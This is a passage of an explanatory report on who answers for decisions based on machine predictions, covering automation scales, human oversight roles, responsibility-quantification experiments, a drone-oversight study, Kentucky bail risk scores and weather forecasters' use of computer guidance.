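# Human accountability for machine predictions at different levels of automation

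## Predictions, human roles and what it means to be accountable

Institutions now routinely act on computer estimates of whether a storm will strike, how long a patient will need care and whether a borrower will repay. Accountability for machine predictions concerns who must answer for the result. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, the philosopher Trystan Goetze recalls that a slide in a 1979 IBM presentation stated that "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision. Organisations have largely ignored this advice. They usually keep a person in the process as a safeguard, but what that person does varies widely. Two forecasters with the same post and the same formal duty may handle the computer's forecast differently, with one rewriting it and the other passing it on unchanged.

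### From a prediction to an action

In this report, a prediction is a machine's estimate of something not yet known, such as a probability, a score, a class or a date. For example, a road authority might run a model that uses sensor readings and maintenance records to estimate how likely each part of its bridges is to fail. The prediction for one steel hanger might be a 30% chance of failure within a year. Interpretation is judging what that figure means for this hanger, how far to trust it and what it calls for. An engineer might know, for instance, that a crew replaced the hanger's pin last month and that the records do not show it yet. The decision is the choice between closing a lane, replacing the hanger, inspecting it again in a month or leaving it alone. The action is what the crew then does on the bridge.

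The decision to replace the hanger depends on the costs of replacement and failure as well as the 30% probability of failure. Suppose that replacement costs €200,000 and removes the risk, while a failure would cost €1 million in repairs, closure and injuries. Waiting a year carries an expected loss of 0.3 × €1 million, or €300,000, so replacement is cheaper. In general, with a probability of failure *p*, a replacement cost *C* and a failure loss *L*, replacement is cheaper when *p* × *L* exceeds *C*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *C*/*L*. Here the threshold is 20%. If the authority instead puts the loss at €500,000, the threshold rises to 40% and waiting is cheaper. The model estimates only *p*, so someone has to estimate *L*, including a price on injury, and judge whether hangers scored at 30% really do fail about three times in ten.

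An authority with ten thousand parts will not repeat this reasoning for each one. Somebody sets the threshold once in the software, and from then on the engineer sees a red or a green mark. Whoever chose 20% decided in advance how to interpret every prediction. A red mark looks like a measurement to the engineer, but it depends on that person's judgement about costs and trust.

The outcome alone also doesn't show whether anyone judged well. If the hanger holds for the year, that doesn't make the prediction wrong, since seven in ten such hangers should hold. An inquiry into a single case therefore has to examine the evidence, the threshold and the reasoning. Some predictions are even harder to check. *Shaping Our Tools* (2020), in Kevin Werbach's collection *After the Digital Tornado*, distinguishes algorithms that predict a recorded event, such as a patient's return to hospital within thirty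 days, from algorithms that emulate an expert's judgement, such as whether a patient has pneumonia. Anyone can check a readmission prediction against the admission log, but checking a pneumonia prediction requires doctors who can still make the diagnosis themselves.

### Scales of automation

The level of automation is how much of the work the machine does, from gathering information to acting. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed the best-known scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulators. According to the later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Most writers use a condensed version, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) reproduce and criticise in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. It is paraphrased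 below.

| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Every decision and action |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Choosing among them |
| 3 | Cuts the options down to a few | Choosing among the few |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Taking it or doing something else |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation after approval | Approving or refusing |
| 6 | Carries it out unless a veto comes in time | Objecting before the deadline |
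| 7 | Acts and always reports afterwards | Reading the report |
| 8 | Acts and reports on request | Thinking to ask |
| 9 | Acts and itself determines whether to report | Reading whatever arrives |
| 10 | Acts without reference to the human | Nothing |

The step from level 5 to level 6 reverses the default, though it looks small. At level 5, the hanger can't be replaced until an engineer approves, so the work is delayed if she is on holiday. At level 6, the order goes out unless she objects, even if she is away.

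The scale is famous, but a level number alone cannot show who is making the decision. Sheridan and Verplank's own title limited the scale to "a single elemental decisive step", and Johnson and colleagues complain that later researchers applied it to whole systems and teams. They also doubt that the levels form a true order. A machine that only fetches options seems to rank below one that selects among them, but if the human cannot see what the machine filtered out, the machine may be controlling the decision. In the bridge example, if the software forwards ten parts out of ten thousand, the engineer decides only about those ten.

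Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens answered part of this criticism in 2000 by dividing the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each stage can have its own level of automation. The road authority's sensors and model do nearly all of the acquiring and analysing, while people still decide and act. Prediction belongs to the analysis stage. Interpretation spans analysis and decision and has no stage of its own, so it is easy to overlook when designers divide the work between people and machines. Johnson and colleagues argue that the stages still leave out how the human's tasks and the machine's depend on each other. Driving has a separate scale of levels.

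### Five human roles

A grid of ten levels at each of four stages is too fine for comparing fields as different as weather forecasting and consumer credit. Five human roles are enough: consulting, editing, confirming, supervising and absent. These roles are a simplification made for this comparison, not an established standard, and real jobs often fall between two of them.

When the engineer is *consulting*, she inspects the hanger, reads its file, considers the 30% alongside them and forms her own view of the risk. When she is *editing*, she opens a draft assessment that already contains the 30% and the recommendation to replace, and she lowers the figure to 10% because she knows about the new pin. The evidence may be identical in both roles, but in editing her thinking starts from the machine's answer. When she is *confirming*, the hanger is already on the replacement list, and the order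 goes out on Friday unless she removes the hanger from the list. When she is *supervising*, the system closes the lane as soon as a score crosses the threshold, and she watches the screens for forty bridges and can reopen a lane. When she is *absent*, the system closes lanes and orders parts with no engineer looking at any individual hanger. People only build the system, set its threshold and perhaps audit its yearly totals.

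*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies such arrangements by a different test, borrowed from computability theory, which is whether the human's answer can change the result. It calls a question to the human a "real query" only if different answers lead to different sets of possible outcomes. A question that only lets the human stop the machine does not count. "Trivial monitoring" has no real queries, as when a driver can only accept or reject the one route a planner offers. "Endpoint action" has a single real query at the very end, as when the driver chooses among several routes. "Involved interaction" has many, as when the driver takes part from the choice of destination onwards. People in the same one of the five roles can fall into different categories. A confirming engineer who can only strike the hanger off the list is a trivial monitor, however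 senior she is, but she performs an endpoint action if she can substitute a different repair.

Chiodo and colleagues argue that more human involvement can make accountability less clear in one respect. Each real query exposes the process and makes it easier to explain, because the machine must ask a person a question they can understand. But the final result then mixes many human and mechanical contributions, so it is harder to say whose it was. They regard this trade-off as unavoidable.

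### Four things that "responsible" can mean

Suppose the engineer signs the decision to leave the hanger in place, and then the hanger breaks and the accident injures a driver. Calling her responsible could mean four different things.

- *Accountability* is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. The engineer has it if an inquiry can summon her, reject her reasons and discipline her.
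- *Causal responsibility* is how far her own contribution determined the outcome, whether or not she deserves blame. If the software would have left the hanger in place whatever she did, her share is close to nil. Experimenters have tried to put a number on it.
- *Moral responsibility* is whether she deserves blame.
- *Liability* is the legal duty to compensate or to undergo punishment. It can fall on the road authority even if nobody there did anything blameworthy.

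Accountability, causation and blame can occur in any combination. The head of an authority may have to account for a decision he never saw, and an engineer who caused an accident may deserve no blame because the records she relied on were false.

Accountability in particular requires a second party who is entitled to ask for reasons. Goetze, in the Blog of the APA, gives the example of a rejected loan applicant, who can ask a human adviser for reasons and, if they are poor, go to the adviser's supervisor or a regulator. An applicant dealing with a computer may get no reasons and have nobody obvious to petition. Greater accuracy does not solve this problem, because even a very accurate system makes some errors, and the people affected still need someone to answer for them. *Shaping Our Tools* concludes that professional systems should be contestable, so that people can challenge a prediction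 and engage with it, which requires more than publishing the code or attaching an explanation.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Philosophers usually hold that people are morally responsible for something only if they controlled the actions that brought it about and were in a position to know what they were doing. Automation weakens both control and knowledge. A consulting engineer fully controls the decision, a confirming engineer controls it until Friday, a supervising engineer controls it only if she notices the closure in time, and an absent engineer does not control it at all. Knowledge declines too. The consulting engineer has seen the hanger, while the supervising engineer has seen only a coloured mark. If the model is a large neural network, even its makers may be unable to explain why the mark is red.

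In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions for responsibility. His argument concerned machines that learn from data and experience, so that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully foresee their behaviour. Goetze adds an organisational cause. Large teams build these systems and large institutions run them, so even where several people had some control and knowledge, each person's share may be too small to justify much blame.

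The common reply is to look at the people who made earlier decisions about the system. Some work for the provider, the organisation that makes the system, and chose its data and design. Others work for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, and they bought it, set its threshold and decided how many engineers to keep. Goetze's essay in the Blog of the APA cites a 1990s proposal by Helen Nissenbaum, a scholar of computer ethics, that software developers should face strict liability, as makers of hazardous materials do, even when they have done nothing technically wrong. This would close the gap in legal responsibility, but it would not show that anyone deserved blame.

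For predictions, the upstream reply is stronger than the word "gap" suggests. An authority that sets the threshold at 40% cannot know which hanger will break, but it knows that hangers scored at 30% will stay in place and that, if the model is right, three in ten of them will fail within the year. Because it controls the threshold and knows the failure rate, it comes close to meeting both conditions. The reply is weaker when the harm comes from an error that nobody had reason to expect, such as a confident but wrong score for a new alloy. The people upstream then controlled the deployment, but they meet the knowledge condition only if they should have tested for the error, and what testing they should have done is open to dispute.

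Goetze would fill the remainder by changing what we ask of developers and deployers. We expect parents to apologise, explain and put things right when their children cause harm, even though they do not control everything their children do. Developers and deployers have a similar relation to their systems, which Goetze calls moral entanglement, and should take responsibility in the same forward-looking way, including by replacing a system whose decisions they cannot explain. This is a persuasive account of decent conduct, but it gives the injured driver no power to compel anyone, and Goetze offers it as a complement to legal and professional rules.

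A responsibility gap leaves nobody to blame. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite error, in which people too readily blame someone who had little control over the system, usually the person nearest to the accident. She called this a *moral crumple zone*, because the human absorbs the blame and protects the system, as the crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Besides being unfair to that person, this can allow a faulty system to stay in use, as Chiodo and colleagues point out, since an organisation that has found someone to blame has less reason to examine its software. *Shaping Our Tools* likewise warns that new technology can move power away from professionals without changing the liability rules.

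### Why a person may stop judging

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output and overlook or discount contrary evidence. It produces errors of commission, as when the engineer orders a replacement because the mark is red although her own inspection found the hanger sound, and errors of omission, as when she misses a crack because no mark appeared. Both specialists and beginners show it, and it tends to grow as the machine proves reliable. Because deferring to a system that is usually right is often sensible, the bias is hard to condemn. It does harm in the minority of cases where the engineer had better evidence and did not use it. It is also easy to mistake for a purely personal failing. Chiodo and colleagues list automation bias and fatigue among the ways human oversight breaks down, alongside workflow faults such as too little time to react or too little power to intervene.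 They expect the human weaknesses to be a particular risk where the person can only let the machine proceed or halt it.

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), explained much of this before machine learning came into wide use. It dealt mainly with process plants, where designers automated what they could and left the operator to watch the rest and take over in an emergency. Skills fade without use, so the operator who takes over is out of practice when the plant is behaving abnormally and takes more skill than usual to run. Operators who ran a plant by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for its state, which someone called in suddenly cannot do. Even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour, and making them keep a log does not help much, because people can write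 numbers down without noticing them. The worst problem is that the operator has to check a computer that was installed because it does the job better than the operator, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The loss of skill and the difficulty of checking a better-performing machine also apply to the bridge engineer, but the limits on visual watch do not, because the engineer reads scores at a desk and need not monitor a display.

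### The role on paper and the role in practice

Bainbridge described an operator's job that gives no chance to maintain the necessary skill as "very boring but very responsible". In the same year, the US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) noted the spread of jobs that combine "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Both phrases describe a gap between a person's role on paper, as set out in the job description, manual or statute, and their role in practice. The role in practice is what the person has the time, evidence, skill and authority to do. A person who formally interprets predictions but in practice repeats them is *shadowing* the machine.

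The difference between an engineer's official role and her actual one is hard to see from outside. Suppose the road authority's rules make her a consultant, who must weigh each score against her own inspection. Suppose she also receives two hundred scores a day, cannot visit the bridges, and must write a justification only when she departs from the recommendation. In practice, she then confirms the recommendations. After an accident, her signature will suggest that she judged the hanger herself, and only the workload and the rules about justification will show how little freedom she had to use her own judgment.

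One measure of human oversight is the override rate, the share of cases in which the human's decision differs from the machine's output. If an engineer changes one recommendation in two hundred, she may be approving the rest without checking them, or the model may be very good and she may be catching its only mistake. To interpret the rate, we also need to know how often the model is wrong, whether the recommendations she changes are the wrong ones, how long she spends on each recommendation, and what happens to her when she disagrees.

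## Experiments on how machine advice changes human responsibility

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a measure of how much of a result came from the person, based on information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty. An override rate doesn't show this, because it only measures how often the person and the machine disagree. Douer and Meyer meant their measure for causal responsibility only, so it doesn't address whether anyone deserves blame.

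### The human share of an outcome

The ResQu model measures how much a person contributes to a decision made with a machine, on a scale from 0 to 1. It compares an observer's uncertainty about the outcome before and after the observer learns the machine's part in it. If the observer can always tell from the software's red or green mark whether the engineer will order a bridge hanger replaced, the engineer scores 0, because she adds nothing to what the software has already settled. If the mark doesn't help the observer predict her decision at all, she scores 1, because the decision comes entirely from her.

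Uncertainty here means Shannon entropy, written H and counted in bits. For an outcome Z with probabilities p(z), H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), so a fair coin toss carries 1 bit and a certain outcome carries none. The full definition is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

where Z is the action finally carried out, Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's measurements, Yₐ is its analysis and Yₛ is the action it selects. The upright bar means "given", so the numerator is the uncertainty that remains once all of the machine's steps are known. If the machine produces one of two outputs, Y, and a person then makes the final choice between two actions, X, the formula shrinks to

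Resp = H(X | Y) / H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

where H(X, Y) is the entropy of the two together. (Several later papers on the model misprint the H(Y) in the numerator as H(X).)

Suppose the software marks half of all hangers red, and the engineer follows the mark 95% of the time, whether it is red or green. She then orders a replacement for half of all hangers, so her decision has an uncertainty of 1 bit. Once the observer knows the mark, the remaining uncertainty is −(0.95 log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 log₂ 0.05), or about 0.29 bit, so her share is about 29%. Her share would be 8% if she followed the mark 99% of the time, and zero if she always followed it.

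The same override rate can produce a very different share. If the software marks only 1% of hangers red and the engineer still departs from the mark 5% of the time, she replaces 5.9% of hangers. Most of those had a green mark, so the decision to replace them was hers, and her share rises to about 89%. An acceptance rate alone, such as the one for Spanish police officers who use a risk score for domestic violence, therefore can't show how much the officers contribute.

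A high share also doesn't show good judgement. An engineer who decided on each hanger by tossing a coin would score 100%, because her decisions would be independent of the software's marks, while one who did the opposite of every mark would score zero.

### When the machine discriminates better than the human

Douer and Meyer next asked what share of the responsibility a person would have if they used the machine as well as possible. Their example was a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets while a human decides whether to engage, but the mathematics applies to any alert that a person can accept or reject. They modeled both the human and the machine with signal detection theory, in which each uses a noisy reading to assign an object to one of two classes. The sensitivity *d′* is the distance between the average readings for the two classes, in standard deviations.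 With a neutral threshold, a detector with a *d′* of 1 catches 69% of defective items and wrongly flags 31% of good ones. At a *d′* of 2.3 it catches 87% and wrongly flags 13%.

The human share of responsibility depends mostly on the ratio of the machine's sensitivity to the human's. When the machine is more than twice as sensitive, the human share falls below 20%, and when it is more than three times as sensitive, the share is close to zero. When the human is more than three times as sensitive as the machine, the share is close to 100%. When their abilities are equal, the share is 40–60% if both are good and 60–80% if both are poor, because a human with poor judgement has little reason to defer to an equally poor machine. These figures follow from sensible behaviour, since a person with weak evidence who knows that the machine has strong evidence does best by nearly always following it,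 and following it lowers their share.

The 20% result holds only if the operator and the machine's designers have the same priorities. If the designers care most about avoiding missed targets and the operator cares most about avoiding false alarms, the machine will flag objects that the operator would not, and its flags will be less useful to the operator no matter how good its sensors are. With a machine three times as sensitive as the human, the operator's calculated share of responsibility is under 10% when their thresholds are similar but rises to 40–50% when the thresholds differ more than tenfold.

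The model gives the operator the same share of responsibility whether the system waits for approval or proceeds unless the operator stops it. Douer and Meyer conclude that the difference between these two arrangements is sometimes smaller than people suppose. But they reach this result by leaving time out of the model and assuming that the operator always responds soon enough. The step from approval to veto on the Sheridan–Verplank scale determines whether the system acts while the operator is on holiday, and the model doesn't cover that case.

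They acknowledge other limits. The measure assumes that the abilities and working conditions of the human and the machine stay constant, though real people learn, tire and grow complacent. It also assumes that long observation would reveal the true frequencies. The calculated values assume a perfectly rational user who knows exactly how good the machine is and has a source of information independent of it. The measure is also an average over many cases, so it can't be used to apportion responsibility for a single accident.

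### A share of zero and the blame for spoiled milk

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the formula to a cheese factory in Israel. A sensor on each of thirty milk tanks sends an alert when the tank is empty, and the control-room operator then presses a button that flushes the tank with detergent. About once a month, a short circuit makes a sensor report that a tank is empty when it still holds milk. If the operator then presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. The operator can instead climb the tank and look inside, which holds up production for 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels if the alert was correct.

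An alert is true with a probability of 0.99975. The operators estimated that they could tell the state of a tank from memory nine times in ten. But even when an operator believes after an alert that the tank still holds milk, the chance that it does is only about 0.2%, because true alerts are so much more common than false ones. Pressing the button then has an expected loss of about 11 shekels, compared with about 748 for climbing the tank. The best policy is to obey every alert, so the operator's share of responsibility is zero.

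Five employees then read about a case in which the operator immediately obeyed a false alert and the factory lost 10,000 shekels. The shift supervisor, who had filled that tank half an hour earlier, was out of the control room at the time. One of the five, a control-room operator, thought the action was mostly correct and the operator bore little responsibility for it. The shift supervisor, the quality assurance manager and the chief financial officer all held the operator fully responsible, and a production worker largely agreed. Because the survey included only one person from each job, it shows that such a split can happen but provides little evidence of how common it is.

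The managers complained that the operator should have consulted the supervisor, but the calculation omits that option and compares only pressing and climbing. On the factory's own figures, calling at every alert would mean about 144 calls a day and save at most 1.3 shekels per call on average. Calling only when the operator suspected a mistake could save about 11 shekels per call, which may be worth a minute on the phone. The managers' complaint is therefore reasonable if the operator had some reason to suspect a mistake, but none appears in the scenario.

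Another measure of causal responsibility would have supported the managers' view. Douer and Meyer discuss a "counterfactual pivotality" model that sets a person's responsibility at 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would have made the person's act decisive. The milk would have survived if nobody had pressed the button, so the operator's act was already decisive, N is 0, and the operator is fully responsible. This model judges a single event, here one tank on one morning, whereas the ResQu share is an average over all the alerts that the operator will ever handle. Douer and Meyer prefer the average because they want to help designers, who must choose a system before anyone knows which alert will be false.

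The main objection to using the measure after an accident remains. A reviewer who could have overridden the machine but did not may deserve blame even if her share is zero. The formula counts only what people do, so an engineer who always follows the mark because she has no means of checking it gets the same score as one who always follows it and never opens her own inspection report. The second engineer's share is zero because she failed to check, so it does not excuse her.

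The model partly overcomes this objection. If the calculated share for a competent engineer with that inspection report is 40% and the engineer's measured share is zero, the difference is evidence that she neglected something, but only as a habit. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) addresses individual cases, offering one measure for repeated interactions with a system and two for a single past interaction. All three measure causation, so an inquiry would still have to decide separately what the person ought to have done.

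People seem to base blame heavily on what someone ought to have done. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham gave 628 participants across three studies short stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine both acted autonomously. Participants blamed agents that violated a norm more than agents that conformed, and the difference was the same for humans and machines. In the third study, blame for one agent reduced blame for the other. If this carries over to real inquiries, a reviewer's best defence is to show that following the machine was the correct procedure, and calculating her causal share would help only indirectly.

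### Testing the model with rectangles

The calculated shares describe an ideally rational person. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes two laboratory experiments on what people actually do, using a task that imitated quality control in a factory. Students saw a rectangle on a screen and had to accept or reject it. Defective items, which made up 40% of the total, tended to be taller than intact ones, but the heights overlapped. A small square at the top of the screen turned red or green to show a machine's verdict on the item. Students gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one. Each student did 100 trials with each of two machines, and the first 50 with each were mainly practice.

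The first experiment had 60 students. The experimenters made half of them weak judges (*d′* = 1) and half strong judges (*d′* = 2.3) by changing how much the heights overlapped, and each student worked with both a weak and a strong machine. The second experiment had 30 students, all weak judges, who worked with two strong machines. One machine had a threshold suited to the students' own payoffs. The other was set to miss very few defects. It flagged 99.6% of them but also 65% of the intact items, so a red signal was right only about half the time.

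The table shows the share that the model predicted next to the share that the researchers calculated from the students' choices. The last column is the students' average rating of their own contribution, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Student | Machine | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
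| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong, suitable threshold | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong, over-cautious threshold | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The model predicted the order correctly, and the correlation between the six predicted and measured averages was 0.98. Students could also tell fairly well when they were contributing more or less. But a high correlation doesn't mean that the levels match, and in one arrangement they were far apart. When weak judges worked with a strong machine, their predicted share was 12%, but their measured share was 46%, and 43% in the second experiment. This arrangement matters most for policy, since institutions often buy a machine because it outperforms their staff.

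Because of the extra share, weak judges working with the strong machine reached a combined sensitivity of only 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the machine alone. They would have done better to ignore the rectangle and copy the coloured square. Douer and Meyer put this down to students overrating their own ability relative to the machine's. A rule that only required a larger human share would have rewarded this behaviour.

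The students erred in the opposite direction from automation bias, probably partly because they had one simple task and plenty of time, and were told after every trial whether they had been right. The bridge engineer, by contrast, has two hundred scores a day and may wait a year to learn whether a hanger holds. Douer and Meyer warn that the task was abstract and that most participants were Israeli engineering undergraduates.

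Unexpectedly, people's sense of their contribution in both experiments depended more on how good they thought the machine was than on how much they had actually contributed. A reviewer who has heard that a system is excellent may therefore feel less responsible even before making any decisions with it. Douer and Meyer suggest showing operators and their managers regularly updated figures on the performance of both the system and the human, so that they can correct their impressions.

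### Actors and observers

The dairy managers judged an operator from outside, knowing that a loss had occurred. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020) reproduced part of that situation with 30 pairs of engineering students. One student in each pair, the actor, did the rectangle task as a weak judge, first with one machine and then with the other. The second student, the observer, sat behind and watched the rectangles, the machine's signals, the actor's choices and the results. The two could not talk, and afterwards they filled in identical questionnaires in different parts of the laboratory.

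The actors behaved much like the students in the earlier experiments. Their measured share was 81% with the weak machine and 49% with the strong one. Actors and observers both noticed that the actor contributed less when the machine was strong, but observers saw a smaller drop. Actors rated their own contribution at 4.5 with the weak machine and 2.5 with the strong one, while observers rated it at 4.2 and 3.1. When the experimenters asked at the end which machine the actor had relied on more, actors named the strong one far more firmly than observers did.

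The weak machine and the actors were equally sensitive, which made the machine a good test of how people attribute bad results. Actors rated their own ability above the machine's. Observers rated the two about equally if they saw the weak machine first, but rated the machine below the actor if they saw it after the strong one. Douer and Meyer link these differences to the *fundamental attribution error*, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and ability and to overlook their circumstances.

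With the strong machine, actors and observers differed by only 0.6 of a point on a seven-point scale, whereas the dairy's operator and managers were near opposite ends of theirs. This is probably because the observers had watched a hundred decisions with each machine and seen how often it was right, while the managers had read about only one alert, the false one. An accident inquiry also starts from a single failure, so it needs the record of uneventful cases as well as the file on the accident.

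### Overseeing a drone with one permitted action

In the rectangle experiments, the person could always go against the machine. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied what happens when the machine also limits what the person may do. They analysed data from 274 participants who oversaw a simulated delivery drone in ten short video flights. In each flight, a problem such as bad weather or a broken camera made the system hand control to the participant. The screen showed six possible actions, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

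An artificial-intelligence (AI) assistant greyed out the actions that it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. In the first nine flights, it never removed the correct action, so participants with a single action only had to accept it. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants had a bad outcome to consider when they then answered a questionnaire on responsibility.

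When participants had only one available action, they decided faster and more accurately. They also felt less morally responsible for the outcome, and felt that they had done less to cause it and had known less about what they were doing. Reducing the number of actions from six to four or two made no detectable difference to accuracy, speed or felt responsibility.

Participants with only one available action could still refuse it, but they did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. Refusing could not save the drone. Chiodo and colleagues call this trivial monitoring. Having two actions to choose from was enough to make participants feel like decision-makers again.

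People felt responsible even when they had no power over the result. In the final flight, nobody in any group could have prevented the crash, yet people who had chosen among several actions felt more responsible than people who had accepted the only one offered. The mere appearance of a choice seems to make people feel more responsible. Faas and colleagues warn that a designer could add a useless second option so that the overseer feels and looks responsible. They argue that such "pseudo-choices" should not satisfy legal requirements for human oversight.

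It is less clear whether participants shifted the missing responsibility to anyone else. Those with one action did not hold the drone's developer more responsible than other participants did. The results section reports that they rated the AI system's responsibility differently from the six-action group, but the abstract says that views of the system did not change. If the overseer's rating falls while the developer's stays level, the humans involved seem less responsible in total, which is a small responsibility gap. However, the questionnaire left out the organisation that deployed the drone, and participants might have placed some of the responsibility there. The participants were also online volunteers who presumably had little experience of drones, and no real drone crashed.

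Outsiders may not share the overseer's feeling of reduced responsibility. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants judged the people and organisations that the law might hold liable for a machine's wrongful action. They considered a supervisor more responsible, more aware and more deserving of punishment when the machine was supervised than when it was fully autonomous. They considered everyone else connected with the machine less so. Appointing a supervisor thus seems to shift blame from the others to that person, which is how a moral crumple zone forms. Mock-jury studies have examined a similar question about radiologists.

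### Answering for accuracy

If sharing a task with a machine weakens a person's sense of responsibility, making the person accountable might restore it. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, describes one way the weakening could happen. People tend to feel less responsible for a task they share with colleagues, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, and they may treat an automated system like another colleague. If they unconsciously leave part of the job to the system, they would check the system less, which would produce automation bias.

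Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Participants worked on a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was usually right but sometimes missed an event or gave a wrong instruction. The experimenters varied what participants would have to justify. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Participants missed events because their vigilance lapsed, and they followed wrong instructions because they did not take other information into account and believed the aid's judgement was better than their own.

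Accountability therefore worked when it covered the quality of the decision. The road authority in the bridge example asks the engineer to justify her decision only when she departs from the software. By the experiment's reasoning, that rule should encourage her to follow the software, even though the authority would probably describe it as a form of accountability. However, a simulated flight task with an experimenter asking the questions is quite different from a career in public service. Bail courts offer evidence from decisions with real consequences.

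### Bail decisions in Kentucky

In the United States, a judge usually decides whether an arrested person can go home before trial and whether they must first pay money as security. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a score that predicted whether the defendant would miss court or commit a new offence. It also made release without payment the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. Judges could depart from that default, so in this report's terms the score was one input to their decision and the default was a recommendation they could override.

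Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that the law changed how judges set bail but only slightly raised the number of people released before trial. Even that change faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. Missed court dates and new offences before trial rose along with the releases. Despite the careful prediction and the legal default, judges kept using their discretion rather than simply repeating the machine's output, though this did not necessarily make their decisions better or fairer. Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that judges overrode the lenient default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants.

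In a later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. Albright compared cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation, and found that lenient recommendations made lenient decisions more common in borderline cases. Albright proposes that recommendations change judges' incentives. A judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime has made a visible mistake and may face public criticism. If the official recommendation was to release, the judge can point to it and is likely to be blamed less.

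The threshold from the bridge example shows how this could work. Suppose a judge detains a defendant when the predicted risk *p* exceeds *C*/*L*, where *C* is the downside to the judge of detaining someone and *L* is the judge's loss if a released defendant commits a crime. With *C* at 10 and *L* at 100, the threshold is 10%, so the judge detains a defendant with a 15% risk. If a recommendation to release halves the judge's potential loss, the threshold rises to 20% and the judge releases the same defendant, even though the prediction hasn't changed and the judge needn't trust it any more than before.

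This differs from automation bias, because the judge may understand the case and still have a good personal reason to follow the recommendation. If so, training judges to be more sceptical of the score would do little, and requiring them to explain the decisions in which they followed it would matter more. The pattern in the decisions doesn't prove the motive, however. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought it reflected what the legislature wanted. Both datasets also describe Kentucky's courts in the years around the 2011 law, and a court with a different score, default or method of choosing judges could give its judges different reasons to follow or override the recommendation.

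## Weather forecasters and computer guidance

A forecaster who predicts a dry Saturday finds out on Saturday whether the prediction was right, because the forecast doesn't affect the weather. A weather service can therefore store the computer's forecast alongside the official one and check every day which was closer. A judge who jails a defendant until trial, by contrast, never learns whether that person would have appeared in court.

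### How a forecast is made

A forecast usually starts with a numerical model, a program that takes measurements of the present atmosphere and solves the equations of motion and heat to calculate its future state. Some of the model's errors recur. For example, it may repeatedly predict temperatures that are too high in a certain valley because its grid is too coarse to represent the valley.

The second step is a statistical correction. In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, Novak, Bailey and colleagues describe the version this US national centre used for temperature in 2012. For each place, the computer keeps a running estimate of the model's error and subtracts it from the next forecast. The new estimate is 98% of the old one plus 2% of the latest error. If the estimate was 1° too warm and today's forecast was 3.5° too warm, the new estimate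 is only 1.05°. The method removes recurring errors but barely reacts when the model gets a situation wrong for the first time.

Glahn (2020) recalls in *Operational NWP Postprocessing* that meteorologists once called this kind of correction "model interpretation". The correction is still only prediction, because it produces a better number without establishing what people should do in response.

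According to Encyclopédie environnement's *The role of the forecaster*, French forecasters compare the models with satellite images and observations, decide which model has the present weather right, and correct visible faults such as a belt of rain in the wrong place. For warnings, they assign each département one of four colours. They agreed the thresholds with the public authorities, but a forecaster can also consider dry soil or holiday traffic when choosing a colour. Another forecaster might skip these steps and only put the automatically corrected output into words, and the public would see much the same bulletin.

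### Snellman's warning

Leonard Snellman headed scientific services in the western region of the US National Weather Service, where forecasters received computer output as "guidance". In *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977), he wrote that many of them now came to work, accepted the guidance, put it into words and went home without once using their knowledge of meteorology. He called this practice "meteorological cancer" because it was spreading slowly.

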